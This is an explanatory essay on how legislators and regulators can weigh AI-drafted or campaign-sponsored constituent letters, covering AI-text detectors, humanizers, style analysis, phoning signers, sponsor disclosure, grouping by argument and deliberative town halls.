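Some tools use the same technology but leave the sender in charge. In Britain, a service called Objector.ai finds grounds for objecting to local planning applications and writes the formal objection, according to the Los Angeles Times. A resident who knows that a new block will darken her kitchen may not know how to explain that in terms a planning office can use. With the tool, she still chooses what position to take on a change to her own street, and the planning office gets a clearer account of a real problem.

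The objection is then weak evidence of her skill at planning law, but planning officers don't need to judge that. They need to know whether the block would darken her kitchen, which they can check from the plans. The reply that a good argument is good whoever wrote it works well here.

AI drafting works less well when the tool also finds the reasons. Someone who dislikes a project could get a list of respectable objections that she had never thought of and doesn't care about. Each might be valid, and the office would have to consider it, but the office shouldn't infer that residents were worried about all of them. Planning Magazine describes a British service, possibly the same one, that automatically sends a resident's objection to every project under review. If that description is accurate, the objection shows only that she opposes building in general, since she may not have looked at any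 of the projects.

Organised campaigns can be legitimate too. While the Bay Area Council was lobbying to weaken the district's rules, Bay Area Clean Air invited supporters to sign up on its *Standard Sign On* page and promised to deliver each person's "name and message straight to the board". The Sierra Club says its supporters contributed 9,394 petition signatures, sent 1,262 personalised messages and made 10,000 phone calls, and that 146 people attended in person.

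These figures come from the winning side, whose campaign also had a sponsor that chose the position and asked people to act. But a board member who gets a petition can see who organised it and treat it as a count of people who agreed to sign. The 146 people who attended gave up part of a day, and the board could question them. The personalised messages are harder to interpret because a board member has to work out how much of each one came from the person who signed it.

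## How recipients can check and weigh signed messages

A board member who wants to know how much of a letter came from its signer can run the text through a detector, phone the signer, or ask who organised the campaign. Each check catches only some faults.

| Check | Invented name | No consent | Hidden sponsor | AI wording | Insincere view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run an AI-text detector | No | No | No | Often | No |
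| Compare the style with earlier letters | No | Sometimes | No | Sometimes | No |
| Look up the name and address | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Phone the signer | Yes | Yes | If the caller asks | If the caller asks | Sometimes |
| Require senders to disclose AI | No | No | No | If they comply | No |
| Require sponsors to name themselves | No | No | If they comply | No | No |
| Group letters by argument or origin | No | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
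| Ask for facts the office can check | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | No | Sometimes |

The table leaves out polls and meetings with randomly chosen residents because they are alternatives to letters for measuring public opinion, not ways to check letters.

### Detecting AI text

Commercial detectors are now good at recognising unedited text that AI wrote from scratch. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested two of them, Pangram and GPTZero, on 200 human texts and a set of texts from recent language models, and neither made a mistake. Because the test included only 200 human texts, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 1.5%.

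Detectors are less reliable on texts that a person and an AI have both worked on. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested the same two detectors on 642 abstracts of academic papers. Nearly half dated from 2013 to 2015, before modern language models were available. The researchers had Google's Gemini make three new versions of each abstract, then put every text through a "humanizer", software that rewords AI text to evade detection.

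| Version of the 2013–15 abstracts | Pangram flagged | GPTZero flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The author's original | 0% | 0% |
| AI rewrote the abstract | 64% | 38% |
| AI rewrote the abstract with the article to hand | 80% | 45% |
| AI wrote a new abstract from the article | 97% | 84% |
| All three AI versions, after the humanizer | 1.5% | 4% |

Karr and colleagues describe the first kind of rewriting as light editing, and conclude that honest writers who use AI for editing are more likely to be punished than cheats who use a humanizer. But their instructions asked Gemini to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which goes well beyond correcting grammar. A detector that flags the result correctly identifies the wording as AI-generated, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from this that the ideas were not the author's.

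The same mistake could badly mislead an official. Suppose he receives 1,000 letters: 600 that people wrote unaided, 300 that people wrote and then had AI rewrite, and 100 that a sponsor's tool wrote entirely. If Pangram did as well on these letters as on the old abstracts, it would flag about 290, including about 190 that contain a resident's own argument. If the sponsor used a humanizer, Pangram would flag about 195, nearly all of them from residents who had AI rewrite their letters. If he then discarded every flagged letter, he would lose many of the letters he wanted and keep almost all of the sponsor's.

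An office that uses a more sensitive setting to catch partly AI-written letters will also accuse more people who wrote every word themselves. GPTZero and Pangram can label a text "mixed" as well as "AI" or "human". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that both detectors rarely gave the "AI" label to essays that people had written. But when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted less confident judgements, GPTZero's false alarms rose about tenfold.

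Even a perfect AI detector would not show whether the signer believes the message, since a resident may agree with every sentence that AI wrote for her, and a paid human writer can produce a letter that its signer barely believes.

### How much signed text AI writes

Legislators also sign plenty of AI-drafted text. In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker ran the Congressional Record through Pangram, an AI detector. It flagged about 25% of the documents from the latest three months he covered as AI-generated. The share was about 3% for floor speeches but 26% for "extensions of remarks", where members submit tributes, congratulations and commentary in their own names.

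The second figure is much more reliable than the first. If Pangram wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, about a third of the flagged speeches would be false alarms, compared with fewer than one in 25 of the flagged extensions. Decker published the analysis on his blog, and Pangram gave him a lot of free use. The results also can't show whether a member or an aide used the AI. Aides have written for members for almost as long as Congress has existed, so a flagged tribute may only mean that AI replaced an aide as the drafter.

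Readers can sometimes recognize AI text without a detector. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* reports that an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's answer into the public summary of an amendment, including a time and the words "Claude responded". Luna was unconcerned and said that most staff use AI.

Writers rarely disclose that they used AI. By March 2025, a detector flagged 11.2% of the medical articles studied in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026). Few of the articles acknowledged using AI, although the journal JAMA Network Open has a policy on disclosing it. Before AI tools became popular, the detector flagged up to 2.2% of articles each month, so some of the 11.2% are probably false alarms. But it flagged only 40% of the articles that disclosed AI use, so it may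 also miss many written with some AI help.

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) bases the conclusion in its title on results from Pangram, an AI detector. As a check, the researchers ran GPTZero, another detector, on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI and 500 it had labelled as human. GPTZero agreed on 490 of the human articles but only 392 of the AI ones. Estimates of how much AI text is in circulation therefore depend quite a lot on the detector used.

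An office could still use estimates of how much of its mail is AI-written without accusing anyone. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) describes a method that estimates how much of a large collection of text AI has substantially modified. The method gave an estimate of 6.5% to 16.9% for peer reviews written for AI conferences soon after ChatGPT's release. A legislator who learned that the AI share of her mail had risen from 5% to 50% would know to read less into its volume and polish, even without knowing which letters AI had helped write.

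### Recognising a person's style

A recipient who knows the sender might notice that a letter doesn't sound like her. In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) tested whether software could still identify writers after AI had rewritten their messages. They trained it on each person's earlier writing, then had it try to match new messages to their authors.

The study's main model matched 81.5% of the original blog posts to the correct author out of 50. After AI rewrote the posts to be clearer and more professional, the model matched only 15%, compared with 2% for random guessing. For workplace emails from 20 people, the rate fell from 71% to about 19%. Ordinary grammar-correction software lowered the rate for blogs by only 15 points. Even when the AI was asked to preserve the writer's voice, its rewriting removed most of what the model relied on.

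Having more messages helped identify the author only if people had written them unaided. In a test with 20 bloggers, eight original posts were enough to identify every author, but accuracy on rewritten posts levelled off near 50%.

Malik and Awan measured how well software can recognise a writer, and a friend may do better. Friends know each other's jokes, worries and relatives, as well as each other's punctuation. In a comparison with news articles, AI rewriting barely affected the main model's ability to identify journalists, because each wrote about a familiar subject. What a person writes about can therefore identify her even after AI has erased her style.

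An unfamiliar style is weak evidence that a letter to a legislator is forged. A stranger may have used a resident's name, or the resident may have used AI for the first time. The legislator also usually has no earlier letters from the resident for comparison.

### Asking the signer

The most direct check is to ask people whether they wrote in, but it is difficult to get an answer. South Coast staff heard back from five of the 172 people they contacted, or about 3%. At that rate, they would have needed to contact about 1,700 people to hear from 50.

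A better check is to choose a few signers at random and try hard to reach all of them. If one letter in ten is forged, reaching 29 randomly chosen signers gives a 95% chance of finding at least one who denies writing the letter. Staff can phone 29 people in an afternoon or two. Signers they never reach remain a problem, because a campaign that invents names may also invent phone numbers.

An office could instead send each signer a confirmation email and accept the letter only after she clicks a link. The signer does the work of confirming while the letter is still fresh in her mind. This would stop someone from using a resident's real email address without her knowledge. The check would fail if the campaign supplied an address it controlled, and it would exclude sincere signers whose confirmation emails went to spam.

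A recipient can learn much more from a phone call than from a click by asking the right questions. The answer to "Did you send this?" shows only whether the sender consented. If asked how she came to write, she may say that somebody texted her a link, which suggests a sponsor was involved. Asking what has happened with her water lets her describe it in her own words. The last two questions don't accuse her of anything, which matters because a call from a government office about whether she really wrote a letter could be intimidating.

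Even a good call can't catch the resident whose assistant changed her mind as she wrote.

### Naming the AI or naming the sponsor

Governments could require letters to carry a notice disclosing that AI wrote the text, or who organised and paid for the campaign. The sponsor's name is more useful, because the reader then knows whose interests to take into account.

The earlier persuasion experiments support this indirectly. A warning about ChatGPT's political lean made it less persuasive, while a label that only disclosed the use of AI made no difference. Neither experiment tested constituents' letters, but an official who was notified that a gas company paid for a campaign would know what to look for.

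An AI notice also groups people who have little in common, such as a man who had AI correct his grammar and someone who signed a sponsor's draft unread. Honest senders would face the disclosure penalty, and the medical journals' experience suggests that many others would not disclose their use of AI.

A sponsor runs many letters through one campaign, so the duty to disclose can fall on a single organisation. Investigators can check the sponsor's disclosure against its invoices, which is far easier than proving that a resident used ChatGPT at home.

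Sponsors can evade the duty by using a friendly-sounding group name. The attorney general would have learned very little from seeing "Neighbors for Strong Communities" on a letter about a film-studio merger. A useful rule would have to require the name of whoever paid. One real objection is that donors to small or unpopular causes may fear harassment. A threshold could exempt neighbours who share a draft by email while still covering a consultant who contacts half a million people.

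Sponsor disclosure also misses letters that have no sponsor but repeat the same AI model's mistakes. A notice on AI-drafted letters would help a little with these, but estimating how much of all the mail was drafted with AI might help as much without burdening people who admit to using it.

Malik and Awan point out that the label "AI-assisted" also doesn't show whether a message still reflects its author's distinctive style. A resident might give officials more information with a notice stating that they chose the position, supplied the story and read the final text. Nobody seems to have tested whether officials would find this notice helpful or whether senders would fill it in truthfully.

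### What the law covers

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, covers very few of these letters. It forbids using a bot to mislead someone online about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. It defines a bot as an automated account whose actions are all, or nearly all, not the result of a person. When a resident approves a draft and sends it, that action is the result of a person, even if AI wrote the draft. Even a fully automated letter about heat-pump rules would probably fall outside the law, because it concerns a regulator's decision rather than an election.

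Federal guidance addresses the problem more directly but isn't binding. In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, issued recommendations on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. It encouraged agencies to use software that groups identical comments. It also recommended letting people ask agencies to remove or anonymise comments falsely submitted in their names.

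That remedy depends on people finding the comment. In the Bay Area campaign, the emails went straight to board members, so residents couldn't have found their names in a public file. The software that groups identical comments is also less useful now that a sponsor can vary every sentence.

The California legislator who introduced a 2026 bill on AI and public comment cited the South Coast and Bay Area campaigns, whose operators deny that AI wrote the letters. A rule that applied only to AI-written text would therefore not help until someone disproved those denials. A rule requiring campaigns to name their paying clients and keep a record of each signer's approval would address the complaints in both cases, whether or not AI wrote the letters.

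### Grouping letters by argument

An office can limit the damage from hidden drafters by reading similar letters together. If 800 letters make the same three points, staff can evaluate those points once and record separately that 800 people signed.

Brazil's lower house already does something similar on a large scale. It runs online polls on draft laws and invites people to explain their views. Some drafts attract tens of thousands of comments, according to *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, Wilson's 2025 written testimony to the US House of Representatives. An AI tool called Ulysses 6 groups comments that share an argument, even when the wording differs, and presents the main arguments for and against.

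Beth Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, described a related system in Brazil's Senate at the same hearing in December 2025. People submit questions for committee hearings, and AI helps staff remove duplicates and group similar questions. The Senate received 46,000 questions for 546 hearings in 2023 (about 84 per hearing) and 69,000 for 440 hearings in 2024 (about 157 per hearing). According to the transcript in the Committee on House Administration's *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* (2026), staff told Noveck that senators phone to ask for their lists of questions when these are late. This account is second-hand, but it suggests that at least some senators find the lists useful.

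These systems show that grouping is practical, but not that it can identify a common drafter. Letters may share an argument because one model wrote them or because the senders experienced the same event, such as a burst pipe. Technical details, such as a common sending address, are better evidence of a shared platform, but a campaign can avoid leaving them by asking supporters to paste the text into their own email.

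Grouping can also hide a letter that raises something new, so staff should read the letters that fit no group and a random few from each large group. In *The Future of Constituent Engagement* (2025), Michael Neblo, a political scientist at Ohio State University who also testified, warns that careless systems may distort representation by favouring "the loudest or most automated voices".

Sorting messages by length would work poorly. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence in comments on federal AI policy, left out every comment under two pages. This removed 10,452 comments. Individuals wrote at least 8,327 of them, or about 80%, and nearly all the rest were form comments. The rule made sense for studying citations, but an agency that adopted it would discard short letters that residents wrote themselves while keeping letters that AI had lengthened to three pages.

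### Checking reasons and local facts

After staff have grouped the arguments, they can check each general claim, such as a figure for the rise in bills, once for the whole group.

Personal claims need a different approach. McCabe, the legislator who won't treat AI manifestos as constituent engagement, asks people for their "actual thoughts" in their own words. The request is understandable, but it favours people who write easily, and a model can write plain, slightly clumsy prose if asked. It would be better to ask for things that only the resident has, such as the street, the date the water turned brown, a photograph or a copy of the bill. AI can invent such details too, as it did when it made up a memory of hard times for an opponent of the Paramount merger, but a recipient can catch an invented burst pipe by checking the repair records.

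A little evidence suggests that AI text still contains fewer specific details. Decker found that speeches in the Congressional Record flagged as AI were wordier and referred less to particular bills, or to anything specific. But members may use AI more for routine speeches, which could explain the difference. A sponsor could also tell its AI tool to add street names, so the value of a local detail is that the recipient can check it.

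Checking the facts in letters takes staff time, so an office will only do it when those facts matter to the decision. For a vote on repairing one treatment plant, 20 letters with dates and addresses are worth checking. Few letters about an abortion vote contain anything to check, and the legislator mostly wants to know what her constituents think.

### Asking people who did not write

Even before AI, letters were a poor way to find out what constituents as a whole think, because most constituents don't write. *Constituent Engagement Survey Results* (Moses, Neblo and Minozzi, 2025) reports that about 22% of 1,001 Americans surveyed said they had contacted a member of Congress in the past year. People exaggerate such things, and Neblo puts the true figure at about one in seven. People with degrees are more likely to write.

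Pollsters choose their respondents, so a sponsor can't enlarge one side by finding more supporters. A random sample of 1,000 people estimates public opinion to within about 3 percentage points. The 20,000 emails the South Coast board received could not provide such an estimate. But polls collect quick answers, often from people who have never thought about the issue, and whoever writes the questions can influence the result.

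Neblo recommends "deliberative town halls". His institute draws a random sample of constituents, invites them personally to an online meeting with their member of Congress, and compares those who attend with a control group. He told the hearing that no member had lost constituents' trust by holding one. In the first round, participants submitted more than 1,400 questions, and the organisers had to remove none for abuse. Across his studies, 94% of participants said the meetings were valuable for democracy and that they would attend another.

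The hearing's chair, Stephanie Bice, asked how the organisers knew that participants were constituents. Neblo answered that each person gets a verified link. According to the Committee on House Administration, he said an invited person could still pass the link on, but he thinks this happens very rarely, if at all. The invitation therefore guards against invented names and names used without consent, and live questions make it harder for a drafter to supply everything the participant says. Someone could still read out a question that AI wrote, but the member can ask a follow-up.

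Neblo's institute designs these meetings, so he has an interest in their success. People who accept an invitation may also differ from those who decline. In the survey, 66% said they would be interested in online policy discussions among randomly chosen citizens, and about two-thirds thought such discussions were more legitimate than the current process. Far fewer may attend, and the researchers warn against treating these answers as predictions.

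The larger drawback is that random samples miss small groups with serious problems. Suppose brown water affects 50 of a district's 300,000 households. A random sample of 1,000 households has only about a 15% chance of including even one of them. A legislator can learn about the problem from an affected household's letter, but probably not from the sample. Polls and meetings should replace the tally of letters, but staff should keep reading the letters for problems nobody had thought to ask about.

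### How offices treat suspected AI mail

Some officials now judge by the writing itself whether AI drafted a letter. McCabe thinks AI letters are easy to recognise by their balanced paragraphs, long lists of numbered demands, and statute numbers and dollar figures stated with total confidence. He also looks for language that doesn't match the named writer's education or background.

He can't know how often he is right, because nobody tells him which letters he misjudged. The last clue is especially risky because it requires him to guess how educated a constituent is and then distrust her for writing better than he expected.

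His practical complaint is stronger. AI can write a 2,500-word rebuttal in 30 seconds, and a conscientious legislator may need hours to check and answer it. Some constituents reply to every answer with another essay. McCabe still promises to give serious time to serious questions, including from people who disagree with him. He accepts AI as a research tool and concedes that some of the procedural questions in these essays are fair. An office could save time by answering the fair question in a paragraph and ignoring the rest, without having to decide who wrote the letter.

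Other offices have restricted how people can submit messages. Ireland's environmental-information commissioner, for example, refused appeals by email. This makes submitting harder for everyone, including disabled people and others who find post difficult.

Members of Congress and their staff also use chatbots to sort constituents' letters, and House rules allow AI to draft replies as long as staff leave out the constituent's identity, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Most of the staff interviewed said they didn't know the rules, and nobody could name a case of either chamber punishing someone for breaking them. AI may therefore write both a constituent's letter and the reply, with neither signer reading closely.

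Constituents may not feel heard by such a system. Only 21% of survey respondents thought a chatbot on a member's website would be an effective way for members to hear from people like them. Neblo argues that AI should be "a subsidy for human attention, not a substitute". By that standard, using AI to group letters is worthwhile only if someone spends the time saved on reading letters or meeting constituents.

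### What suspicion costs

Blanket suspicion of AI-drafted messages is hardest on people who need help writing. Someone who speaks English as a second language may have a precise complaint about her water but no confidence in her grammar. If AI rewrites her letter, a detector may flag it, and a reader may decide the words are too good to be hers. If she writes without help, the reader may not understand her complaint.

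Karr and colleagues argue that detectors add to the difficulties of multilingual writers, although they did not study these writers as a group. They found that texts with more long words and academic vocabulary tended to get higher AI scores. The texts included AI rewrites, so this doesn't show that formal human writing gets higher scores. The hiring experiments give better evidence of the possible loss, since evaluators judged people from non-English-speaking countries more accurately when those people could use ChatGPT.

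AI could help many people contact Congress. Among people in the survey who had not done so in the past year, 37% said it was too difficult and 22% said it took too much time. Some of them would probably write for the first time if AI helped them find the right office and explain their problem clearly. An office that discards AI-assisted letters would discard theirs along with those from the sponsors' recruits.

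Suspicion may also discourage people who write unaided, if they expect officials to dismiss their letters as AI-written. Schiff and colleagues planned an experiment that could test this. They would tell randomly chosen Americans how people and advocacy campaigns can use language models to write to politicians, then ask whether participants thought their representatives valued such messages and whether they still intended to write. Searches found no published results.

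Without those results, nobody knows whether the effect exists or how large it is. Learning about AI could encourage some people to write, since AI makes writing easier. But about 40% of the people in the survey who had not contacted Congress already said that members don't care about the concerns of people like them. An official who announces that he ignores letters that sound like AI gives them another reason not to write.
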